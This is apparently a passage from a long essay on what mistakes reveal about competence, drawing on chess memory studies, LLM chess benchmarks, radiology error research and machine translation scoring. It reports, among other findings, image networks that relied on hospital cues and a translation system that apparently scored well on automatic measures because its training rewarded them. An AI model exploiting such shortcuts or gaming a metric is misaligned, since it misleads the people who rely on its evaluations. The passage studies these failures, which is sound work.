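Memory experiments suggest that even masters rely heavily on the exact squares pieces occupy. Gobet and Simon mirrored some positions from left to right. A mirror image keeps all the attacks and defences, and unless a player can still castle, it also keeps the result. Yet the share of pieces masters recalled correctly fell from 77% to 63%, and the share for class A players fell from about 35% to 28%. The masters' decline came mostly from leaving more pieces out. When asked afterwards, none of the players seemed to have recognised that the positions had been mirrored.

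Pertti Saariluoma assembled boards from the quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its original place. Such a board may be impossible to reach in a legal game, but players recalled it about as well as a real position. When he swapped two quarters of a single real position, players remembered the swapped parts very badly. Recall after five seconds seems to depend a great deal on familiar local patterns, even in people who clearly understand chess. That limits how much errors in this task can reveal about a player's grasp of the whole position.

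### Experts' false memories

In other fields, too, knowledge can produce mistakes that fit the subject. Castel and colleagues (2007), in *The Dark Side of Expertise*, had people study a list of animal names that were also the names of American football teams. People who knew a lot about football recalled more of the list, but they also recalled more team names that had not been on it. Arkes and Freedman (1984) had earlier found that expertise can both help and hurt recognition memory, and Baird (2003) reported that experts sometimes falsely recall more items than novices do.

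These findings are consistent with the master's tendency to put pieces where they ought to be. They count against the idea that experts make fewer mistakes of every kind, since on some tasks they make more. They also support treating errors that fit a theme as evidence that someone knows the subject, because a person who has never heard of the Chicago Bears has no reason to add bears to the list. But someone can know the names of football teams by association without understanding how football works, so a false memory of this kind is weaker evidence of competence than a misplaced rook that keeps an attack going.

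### Illegal moves and bad moves by language models

Chess also gives researchers a clear way to sort language models' mistakes into illegal moves, which break the rules, and legal moves that are bad for some other reason. The Spectator's *LLM chess* reports that people who got ChatGPT to play chess in late 2022 saw many elementary blunders and illegal moves. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show why researchers should be careful about concluding that a model doesn't know the rules because it makes an illegal move, or that it does because it makes a legal one.

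Many failed moves aren't chess mistakes. *LLM CHESS* (2025) examined 76 models and found that 54 had games that ended abnormally. In 62.1% of the faults, the program running the game could not find a valid action in the model's answer, often because the model had surrounded it with other text or ignored the required format. The other 37.9% were illegal moves, which some models chose even when they were given a list of the legal ones.

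In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) measured these faults separately, with and without giving the models a list of legal moves. The table shows some of the results. Qwen3-8B-Chess is a small model they trained further on chess, and the top-move rate is how often a model finds a strong move.

| Model | List of legal moves? | Unreadable answers | Illegal moves | Top-move rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
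| o3 | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 78.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | No | 0% | 30.7% | 33.8% |

OpenAI's o3 gave an unreadable answer more than half the time but had the highest top-move rate in the table. In another mode of play, only 7.4% of its answers were unreadable, and its top-move rate stayed at about 77%. A tester who counted every failed turn as a chess error would have badly underrated it.

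A program that picked at random from a list of legal moves would never make an illegal one, so legal play with the list is almost no evidence that a model knows the rules. Legal moves are much better evidence without the list, because a typical position allows only about 30 of the 4,032 possible pairs of starting square and destination, and a blind guesser would be right less than 1% of the time. Qwen3-8B-Chess made legal moves on 69% of its turns without a list, which is far above blind guessing. However, a model could do fairly well by repeating moves that are common in games, since these are often legal.

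Qwen3-8B-Chess won seven games with the list and seven without it, so the number of wins doesn't show the difference. *ChessArena* records that the seven wins with the list all ended in checkmate and the seven without it were all by forfeit.

An illegal move can also come from losing track of the board rather than from not knowing how the pieces move. Someone who plays without looking at a board may know how bishops move but try to move one that was captured ten moves ago. To tell the two failures apart, a tester could show the model the current position and ask for every legal move of a single piece. If the illegal moves disappeared, poor tracking would be the better explanation.

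*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) provides some evidence that, as models improve, this kind of failure shifts from the current position to positions several moves ahead. It classified the factual errors in models' commentary on positions. Open-weight models often misread the board itself, putting pieces on the wrong squares, naming the wrong attackers or suggesting illegal continuations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided these errors, but when they described a sequence of several moves, the later moves often no longer fitted the position.

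Software that checked the board and the legality of moves removed most of the simple errors. The remaining mistakes were tactical, such as overlooking a defence or claiming that an idea worked when it didn't. A model with such a tool would seem to have progressed from breaking the rules to misjudging positions, even though its own knowledge hadn't changed. The grading was also imperfect. An AI judge found the errors, and its results for each position correlated at 0.73 and 0.75 with those of two human experts, whose own results correlated at 0.84 with each other.

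Another way to test a model's grasp of the rules is to give it a position that can't occur. *Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis* (2025) includes one with a white pawn on g1. White's pawns start on the second row and only move forward, so none can reach that square. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position for this reason. DeepSeek Chat declared White certain to win, and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gave numerical evaluations ranging from equality to an advantage of nine and a half pawns.

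These answers look like surface pattern-matching, and they may be. But Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, also evaluated the position, putting White about five pawns ahead. This doesn't show that Stockfish is weak at chess, because it evaluates whatever position it receives, and checking whether the position could arise is a separate task. The models' answers are therefore better evidence of whether they check a question than of how well they play.

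The chess site Lichess describes a related test that transforms a board geometrically and checks whether a model's evaluation stays the same, on the grounds that the relations between the pieces don't change. This works for a mirror image if castling isn't possible, but not for a shift. In Lane and Gobet's checkmate example, a model would be right to change its evaluation when the position is shifted.

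Legal but bad moves are harder to sort. Epoch AI (2025) gives models positions in which Stockfish identifies a single best move, and counts only that move as correct. In December 2025 the best frontier model scored below 40%. A sound second choice scores the same as giving away the queen, so the wrong answers could include very different kinds of mistake. A tester could record whether each wrong move responds to a threat in the position, for instance by defending a piece under attack. This would need a chance rate for each position, because the number of legal moves that deal with the threat can range from only one to most of them.

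It also matters which part of a system made the mistake. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a Princeton system that combines a small language model with a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network analyzes the board, and the language model turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. Queen is rated 2697, which is grandmaster strength, but without the network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. A tester who sorted Queen's mistakes would probably learn more about the chess network than about the language model.

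## What separates expert from novice mistakes in reading medical images?

Many of the mistakes radiologists make when reading X-rays and other scans are omissions. When a radiologist misses a tumour and reports a normal chest, the report doesn't show whether the radiologist saw the tumour and dismissed it or never looked at that part of the lung. To tell these misses apart, researchers have recorded where radiologists look.

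### Three ways to miss a tumour

*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a 1978 study in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, and sorted the misses into three classes. About 30% were search errors, in which the eyes never landed on the nodule. About 25% were recognition errors, in which the eyes landed on it briefly and moved on. About 45% were decision errors, in which the eyes stayed on it or kept coming back, but the clinician still didn't report it.

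Kundel and Nodine separated the last two classes by gaze time, with the cut-off at 600 milliseconds within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (2019). But *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021) points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off may put misses in the wrong class.

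The shares of search, recognition and decision errors also depend on the task. When chest X-rays contained a second abnormality besides the one already found, one study attributed 58% of misses to decision errors and very few to search errors. In virtual colonoscopy, where the reader flies through a computer model of the bowel, *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (2019) reports that most misses were recognition errors. A tester therefore needs to compare readers on the same kind of scan before taking a high share of decision errors as a sign of skill.

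The answer is "no nodule" in all three classes of error, so any structure map applied only to the answer treats them the same, and none counts as structure-preserving. A decision error comes closest to preserving structure, because the reader's eyes picked out the right place. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed radiologists the spots they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything, and the radiologists' performance improved. This suggests that some of them had registered more than they reported, but the evidence comes from their gaze and isn't in a written answer.

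The test works in its usual form when a reader reports an abnormality but describes it wrongly, such as by calling a cancer a harmless scar. A tester could then check whether the report still gave the right position or the need for a follow-up scan. The test also works for false alarms, since the reader has marked something to examine. But *CheXthought* (2026) attributes 60–80% of diagnostic mistakes in radiology to perceptual errors, such as missing an abnormality, so a test that needs a wrong description may have to leave out most mistakes.

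Even with eye tracking, a miss can be a poor guide to what someone is able to do. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung CT scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. Their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average, which makes most of these misses recognition errors. All 20 could presumably recognise a gorilla, but they were looking for small, round, white objects.

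Skill can even cause search errors. Experts look at less of an image than beginners do because they learn where abnormalities are unlikely to be. In one study, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung on average, but that part contained 75% of the nodules. This strategy is sensible, but experts who use it will occasionally miss a nodule elsewhere that a beginner who looks at everything might find.

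A map based on position can also count against experts. Radiologists who saw a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for as little as a quarter of a second could tell normal from abnormal cases better than chance, but they did no better than chance at marking the most suspicious place. They could also detect something wrong from an image of only the patient's other breast, which had no visible tumour. The researchers concluded that experts pick up an abnormal texture in the tissue. A test that required the correct position would count these readings as breaking the structure, even though they depended on expertise.

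### Trainees who got worse

Eye tracking can show how readers miss things, but a test of understanding also requires their mistakes to change dependably with skill. In radiology, even the number of mistakes may not fall steadily. In *Cognitive and Instructional Theories of Impasses in Learning*, Lesgold, Gabrys and Magone (1990) revisit X-ray studies that Lesgold and other colleagues published in 1988. The studies compared residents (doctors training as specialists) with radiologists who had at least five years of experience after training. Residents with more than two years of training did worse than both the newer residents and the experienced radiologists.

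Several people happened to take part in one study as junior residents and in a later one as senior residents. Their diagnoses of the same films went from correct to incorrect. The groups were small and included no true beginners, but Lesgold and colleagues describe the effect as consistent.

Lesgold and colleagues list several explanations that psychologists have given for similar setbacks in children. A learner may be moving from a familiar but inadequate way of thinking to a better one that they have practised less, in which case the extra mistakes are a sign of progress. Or the learner may be applying a newly learned rule to cases that look similar but need a different one, much as Köhler's apes dragged boxes to fruit that lay on the ground. The two causes would probably produce different kinds of mistake, but counting wrong diagnoses can't show which is at work. Lesgold and colleagues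 tried to reproduce the setbacks in 19 further experiments with artificial displays and never did so reliably, so the cause is still unclear.

A tester who had studied only beginners and experts would probably misjudge the people in between. The same problem came up in chess, where players just below master level put more pieces on wrong squares than either masters or weaker players. To interpret the mistakes of a half-trained radiologist, or of an AI model that resembles one, the tester also needs examples from the middle stages of learning.

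Lesgold and colleagues also taught people to "diagnose" artificial pictures resembling chest X-rays. Those who were taught how the pictures related to chest anatomy took at least as long to learn as those who weren't, and did no better when the disease moved to a different part of the lung. This is some evidence against the idea that understanding these relations helps with new cases, although a few hundred practice pictures may have been too few for the anatomy lessons to help.

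In dermatology, *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) compared the errors of residents, general practitioners and dermatologists. Total errors fell threefold with expertise, but the share made on typical cases hardly changed (40% for residents, 42% for general practitioners and 40% for dermatologists). If beginners knew only the textbook cases, a larger share of their errors than of the experts' should have been on unusual ones. But this measure only shows which kinds of cases people got wrong, and a beginner and an expert who misdiagnose the same rash may give very different wrong answers.

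### Networks that recognised the hospital

Early AI in radiology shows that when a system relies on a shortcut, its mistakes can look ordinary. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH.

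Each network's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. But ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, scored 0.861. The network's score fell to 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, though that figure is uncertain because they included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

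Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One of its cues was the letter that staff place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. To check whether such cues could affect the diagnosis, they chose groups of patients in which pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Networks trained on these groups did better on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana.

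The problem would have been hard to spot from individual mistakes, because a network that answers yes or no can make only false alarms and misses, and radiologists make both. Someone who sorted the mistakes by hospital might have found that most false alarms came from Mount Sinai and most misses from the NIH, but they would first have needed to suspect that the hospital mattered.

Researchers who built networks to detect COVID-19 in 2020 had a similar problem. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2021) notes that most published studies took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a collection of children aged one to five. A network could do well by distinguishing children from adults, and its errors would reveal nothing unusual until it was tested on a healthy adult. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in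 chest x-rays* (2024) therefore tested networks at hospitals that had not supplied their training images, and also changed which patients counted as healthy or ill.

A newer method changes the image but keeps the question the same. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then replaced each X-ray with another patient's, for which the right answer was the opposite. A system that relies on the image should change its answer.

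LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to everything. Four other systems used the image, but still repeated about half of their correct answers after the image was swapped. A language model given only the text of the question scored 55.3% overall, beating two of the models that received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present. When it wrongly said that a patient had fluid around the lung, its answer would have been identical to that of a radiologist who had misread a shadow. Swapping the image could distinguish the two errors because it tested whether the answer depended on the image.

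### Cancers missed with AI support

Many screening programmes are now testing AI alongside radiologists, which raises the question of whether the two together miss different cancers. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, was the first randomised trial of AI software in a breast screening programme. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also gave the radiologists advice.

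*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial assigned women to the two kinds of screening at random, so both groups should have had about the same cancers to begin with. Standard reading therefore probably missed more small, invasive tumours, and in that sense the misses differed in kind.

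A tumour's size and spread don't show how the reader failed. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are the usual measure of what screening missed. There were 12% fewer with AI support, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of these cancers may have been invisible at the time of screening.

To compare the mistakes themselves, researchers would need to go back to the earlier mammograms and check whether the tumour was visible, whether the software marked it, and whether a radiologist then dismissed the mark. AI support might well reduce search errors by drawing attention to suspicious places. Decision errors could then make up a larger share of the total without any change in what the radiologists understood.

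Software and people also seem to miss partly different cancers. In a British study of 115,973 mammograms, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found that Google's system detected 25% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result. When the researchers ran the system live at 12 sites, without affecting patients' care, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to recalibrate its threshold for flagging a case, a problem the earlier results had not shown.

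### Mistakes in AI-written reports

AI models now also write whole radiology reports, which give a tester more to inspect than a yes-or-no answer. One widely used scheme for classifying errors in these reports comes from ReXVal, a 2023 dataset. Six radiologists compared 200 candidate reports with the originals and counted the clinically significant and insignificant errors in each category. *FineRadScore* (2024) lists the categories, which include false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severity and two that cover comparisons with earlier scans.

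These counts have two drawbacks as a test of understanding. *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out that ReXVal doesn't record why the radiologists judged an error significant, so there is no stated rule that could serve as a structure map. *RadRef* (2026) explains that the candidates are real reports on other patients, picked out by automatic measures of similarity, although other papers describe them as AI-generated. The errors are therefore differences between two patients, and nobody had misread the X-rays.

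ReXVal's candidate reports are what a system would produce if it copied the most similar-looking report it could find, so their errors could also help estimate how often surface pattern-matching preserves task-relevant structure. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) describes two later datasets that, unlike ReXVal, contain reports written by models: RadEvalX, with 100 such reports and eight error categories, and RadEvalExpert, with 624 such reports.

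*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) classes errors as severe if they are critical misreadings of the image and minor if they leave the clinical meaning largely intact. This is closer to the distinction between errors that break task-relevant structure and errors that preserve it. The table shows how further training changed the image descriptions written by LLaVA-Med. The last column is calculated from the other two.

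| Training | Descriptions with severe errors | With only minor errors | Minor, as a share of all flawed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 21% |
| Text-Hallu | 50% | 30% | 38% |

Standard fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of minor errors but made the model worse, since every description now contained an error and slightly more of them were severe. Text-Hallu greatly reduced severe errors, but a model can also do this by making fewer claims, so the reduction doesn't prove that it reads images better.

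A high share of plausible mistakes may be weak evidence of understanding. Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, gave 11 models written descriptions of radiology cases and found that 312 of their 358 wrong diagnoses were "plausible differentials", or reasonable alternatives to the right one. But the models had to choose from a list of such alternatives, and the researchers counted any wrong diagnosis from that list as plausible. Picking from the list at random would therefore produce almost nothing but plausible errors. The 14 off-topic answers, all from two small models, are more informative, because in those cases the models failed even to pick from the list.

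In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists, trainees and AI models to diagnose 50 difficult scans without a list of options. Experienced radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning and sorted the errors into failures to see, failures to interpret and contradictions between the findings and the conclusion.

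Some of GPT-5's errors preserved part of the task-relevant structure. In an image of a shoulder where the collarbone had separated from the shoulder blade, it identified the raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocation of the shoulder joint. Other errors preserved almost none, as when it missed a swelling at the lower end of a ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, and reported cysts in two normal kidneys. In another case, it described signs of over-inflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal. That final answer looks like an ordinary miss because the signs appear only in the written reasoning. Such reasoning plays a role similar to eye tracking, though it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

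Datta and colleagues don't count how often each kind of error occurred, and they didn't apply the same categories to the trainees' and radiologists' mistakes. Their results therefore can't show whether GPT-5's errors resemble a novice's. In November 2025 the same group reported that a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had scored 51%, above the trainees. A larger version of the test in 2026 let models answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best models came close to radiologists in accuracy but often gave wrong diagnoses with high confidence.

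*RadSight* (2026) offers a way to find the source of a miss without relying on a model's account of its reasoning. Models that wrote reports on CT scans often overlooked serious abnormalities. They still failed when asked whether a particular disease was present, and again when asked about simple visual properties of the abnormality, which points to a problem with seeing rather than with medical knowledge. *ClinEdge* (2026) separates out a later kind of error, in which a model makes the right diagnosis but recommends the wrong treatment, such as surgery that is too extensive.

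### Left for right

Suppose an X-ray shows a large pneumothorax on the patient's right side, where air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall and the lung has collapsed. A report describes its size correctly, rules out broken ribs and recommends draining the air urgently, but places it on the left. A surgeon who trusted the report would put a drainage tube into the healthy side.

A second report names the correct side but describes the pneumothorax as moderate instead of large, omits an old healed fracture and wrongly describes the heart as slightly enlarged. It has three errors, while the first report has one, and its wording is further from the correct report. But the surgeon would drain the correct side. Scoring the reports by number of errors or similarity of wording would rank the first report higher, even though it is more dangerous.

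The first report preserves the structure if the map is only for identifying the disease, but breaks it if the map is for deciding where to operate. A patient with pneumonia would usually get the same antibiotics whichever lung was infected, so a map for choosing the drug could leave out the side. A surgeon's map has to include the side, however much else the report gets right. Error schemes have not always included mistakes about the side. *CorBenchX* (2025) criticises an earlier collection of reports with planted errors for omitting confusion between left and right, while *MedEvo* (2026) has a separate category for errors of anatomy that includes the wrong side.

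Naming the wrong side may still be weak evidence of what a reader understands. A chest X-ray normally appears as if the patient were facing the viewer, so the patient's right lung is on the viewer's left. An experienced radiologist can forget this for a moment or write the wrong word. A language model might write "left" for the same reason, or because most similar reports in its training data used that word.

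A tester could distinguish these explanations with a second X-ray that shows the same condition on the other side. A model that wrote "left" both times would be ignoring the side. A model that reversed the sides both times would be telling them apart but misnaming them. That error is just as dangerous for the patient as ignoring the side, but much easier to fix.

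## Does keeping the meaning mark a competent translator?

In translation, the obvious structure map is the meaning of the original text, and professional raters have spent years marking the places where translations lose it. Suppose a German medicine label carries the warning "Nehmen Sie dieses Arzneimittel nicht ein, wenn Sie schwanger sind." It could end up in English in four ways:

- Correct: "Do not take this medicine if you are pregnant."
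- Clumsy but faithful: "If you are pregnant, a taking of this medicine must not happen."
- Fluent, without the "not": "Take this medicine if you are pregnant."
- Word for word: "Take you this medicine not in, if you pregnant are."

Suppose the map takes each translation to whether a pregnant reader learns from it not to take the medicine. The clumsy and word-for-word versions are then structure-preserving errors, because she still learns this from them. The fluent version breaks the structure because she doesn't, although it looks the most like the correct translation. If the proposal is right, competent translators should mostly make mistakes like the clumsy one.

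### Signs and sense

The word-for-word version is an extreme case of sign-oriented translation, which replaces the words of one language with those of another. In sense-oriented translation, the translator works out what the text means and then expresses that meaning. Lörscher (1991), in *Translation performance, translation process, and translation strategies*, found that language learners prefer the sign-oriented approach. He studied 52 German learners of English, mostly students in their early semesters with little or no training in translation. They translated written texts aloud while saying what they were thinking, and shortly afterwards he asked them about the problems they had run into.

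Lörscher (1993), in *Translation process analysis*, compared 45 learners with 22 professional translators and found that the professionals preferred to translate sense and took in much more text at a time. Lörscher (2005), in *The Translation Process*, found that professionals usually worked on whole phrases, clauses or sentences, while students often worked on single words. The professionals kept checking everything they had produced, but the students tended to check only where they had noticed a problem.

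As a result, the students often produced sentences that made no sense or were ungrammatical, even in German, their own language. When they saw their translations some time later, they could hardly believe they had produced them. Lörscher concludes that they were competent in German, but that translating had led them to attend to the words and stop checking the sense.

This partly supports the proposal, because the students' way of working led to mistakes that lost the meaning and the professionals' way mostly avoided them. But a tester who read only the students' translations would have badly underrated their German. A structure-breaking error may show how someone approached a task rather than what they can do. A tester could check by asking the translator to reread the result, since someone who spots the error at once probably had the competence already.

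Lörscher's comparison is also limited evidence. He calls it preliminary, and he found that both groups used much the same problem-solving steps, though in different proportions. The students knew less English than the professionals, so some of their errors came from missing vocabulary. He doesn't report what share of each group's errors lost the meaning, and the test depends on that figure.

### Scoring the medicine label

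Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that EU research projects developed between 2012 and 2018, provides such figures. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for machine translation, and later evaluations have used their scoring. It works in four steps:

1. The rater reads a segment of one or more sentences next to the original and highlights each faulty stretch of text, up to a maximum of five.
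2. The rater gives each error a category. Accuracy errors affect the meaning, for instance by adding, omitting or mistranslating something. Fluency errors affect the form, such as grammar, spelling or punctuation. Separate categories cover terminology, awkward style and local conventions such as date formats.
3. The rater chooses a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it is in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't lose any meaning. Raters can also record a neutral comment about something they would have put differently.
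4. Each major error costs 5 points, each minor error 1 point and each minor punctuation error 0.1. Neutral comments cost nothing. A segment too garbled to analyse costs 25. The final score is the average over all raters, and lower is better.

A rater might score the medicine label like this:

| Version | Errors | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | 0 |
| Clumsy but faithful | Awkward style (minor) | 1 |
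| Fluent, without the "not" | Omission (major) | 5 |
| Word for word | "Take in" for "take" (major), wrong word order in two places (minor) | 7 |

The word-for-word version gets the worst score, even though a pregnant reader would probably understand it and not take the medicine. If the rater thought "take in" was clear enough to be a minor error, its score would drop to 3 and the fluent version would score worst. A translation with five awkward phrases would score the same as one with the missing "not".

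The way the weights were chosen helps explain these results. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and telling systems apart, so the number doesn't mean that a change of meaning is five times as bad as an awkward phrase. Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" level above "major", which is the level that matters most for a medicine label. Freitag and colleagues left it out because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text.

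A tester should therefore ignore the total and look at the individual errors. The accuracy category alone is too broad to identify structure-breaking errors, because many accuracy errors are slight. In Freitag and colleagues' data, 24% of accuracy errors in translations from English to German were major, compared with 69% from Chinese to English. Major accuracy errors are MQM's closest equivalent to structure-breaking errors. By my calculation from their figures, these made up about 10% of all errors in the German translations and 36% in the English ones.

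### How expert raters changed the ranking

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to check the results of the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. They gave professional translators ten translations of each text, some human and some machine. The original raters were less expert. For Chinese to English, they were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human one instead of with the Chinese text.

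The table shows some of the results. Human-P is a German translation that linguists paraphrased as freely as they could. Tohoku and VolcTrans are the machine systems that the professionals ranked highest.

| Translation | Original rank | Rank by MQM | Points for major errors | Points for minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into German: Human-B | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Into German: Human-P | 10 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
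| Into German: Tohoku | 3 | 4 | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| Into English: Human-A | Not ranked | 1 | 2.71 | 0.74 |
| Into English: Human-B | 9 | 2 | 2.81 | 0.82 |
| Into English: VolcTrans | 1 | 3 | 4.26 | 0.79 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Human-P rose from last place to third. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. Such raters mark a translator down for departing from the original wording, even when the meaning is intact.

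In translations into English, people and machines differed little in minor errors, and Human-B received more penalty points for them than any of the other nine translations. The gap between people and machines came from major errors, of which Human-A made about 0.54 per segment and VolcTrans about 0.85. This is good evidence that people and machines differed in how often they misled the reader.

The share of errors that were major differed much less. If each minor point stands for one error, about 42% of Human-A's errors into English were major, compared with 52% of VolcTrans's. Into German, the shares were about 8% for Human-B and 14% for Tohoku. Learning that an error is major would therefore multiply the odds that a machine made it by only about 1.2 for translations into English and 1.9 for translations into German. As with image recognition, the number of structure-breaking errors per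 question is more informative than their share of all errors.

### What translation systems get wrong now

The 2020 ranking is out of date. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed the later WMT results that used MQM and found that a human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of the segments in the human translations contained at least one error, depending on the language pair.

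Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 14 of 16. The translators were professionals, but their work was not always edited the way a published translation is.

For most languages, the 2025 raters used a simpler method than MQM. They marked each error as major or minor, without a category, and then gave the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. Without categories, we can't tell exactly how many of the errors changed the meaning. The table shows results for translations from English into six languages, in segments of about 100 words or more. Error counts are averages over all rated translations, including human ones, and agreement is the correlation between different raters' scores.

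| Into | Minor errors per segment | Major errors per segment | Major, as a share of all errors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.0 | 0.2 | 17% | 0.28 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.3 | 0.4 | 24% | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.8 | 0.3 | 27% | 0.64 |
| Icelandic | 3.2 | 1.7 | 35% | 0.69 |
| Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 2.0 | 54% | 0.85 |
| Maasai | 0.2 | 1.2 | 86% | 0.17 |

Translations into Maasai, an East African language with few written texts for training, were mostly unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. In other languages, the leading systems still had trouble with specialist terms, grammatical gender and unusual input, such as automatic transcripts of speech.

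WMT (2026) planned to have people rate nearly all the systems in that year's evaluation, including weak ones that automatic scores would previously have screened out. A higher share of major errors than in 2025 would therefore not show that translation had got worse.

Raters often disagree about which words are wrong. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured how well professional raters' marks matched in older MQM data, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones, and 0.37 for mistranslations compared with 0.19 for awkward style. Raters agree more about lost meaning than about style, which is encouraging for the test, but even the higher figures are too low to rely on one rater's view of one error.

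Automatic scores are cheaper, but they can depend more on spelling than on meaning. Kim and colleagues planted errors in good human translations, then used automatic measures to score a system's output against the altered translations. A sensible measure should give a lower score when the altered translation no longer matches the output. With XCOMET, one of the best measures, garbling about 30% of the human translation lowered the average score by 0.21, while adding or removing a "not" lowered it by only 0.07. When the planted error was a different name, such as Pablo Picasso for a less famous painter, the score rose in 27% of cases.

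Developers can also train a system to score well on the automatic measures. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair in 2025, but human raters usually placed it lower. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may be because its training rewarded high scores on similar measures.

### Free translation and deliberate omissions

Good translators omit and add things on purpose. A translator might drop the "bitte" ("please") from a German warning because English warnings rarely include it. Freitag and colleagues found that people translating into German lost more points than machines only for additions. When translating into English, people also lost more points than machines for omissions (0.65 per segment compared with 0.51) and for spelling. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators sometimes give up some accuracy to make a text read better.

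This is a problem only for a careless structure map that requires every word of the original to have a counterpart in the translation. A map based on whether the reader would be misled allows a missing "bitte". But testers can't excuse every omission as deliberate, because the raters classed 61% of the omissions in human and machine translations into English, taken together, as major.

AI systems can now translate freely and do it well, too. For the 2025 evaluation, a researcher with experience as a translator reviewed nine Serbian translations of 40 documents. Besides errors, the reviewer marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept the whole meaning and sounded completely natural. These passages made up 5.7% of the words in the translation by a mid-ranked system called GemTrans, 4.2% in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's.

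GemTrans also made many mistakes in grammatical agreement, so its translations were often free and faithful but incorrect. A single reviewer's judgement is limited evidence, but it suggests that sense-oriented results can't be used to tell a professional from a machine. The results don't show whether the system used a process like the one Lörscher described, because he relied on what translators said while they worked.

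The results for Egyptian Arabic show how much depends on the purpose of a translation. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing across the Arab world. The human raters followed their instructions and gave these translations zero, which explains why they agreed so well. Four language models tested as graders had the same instruction but gave high scores because the translations were accurate.

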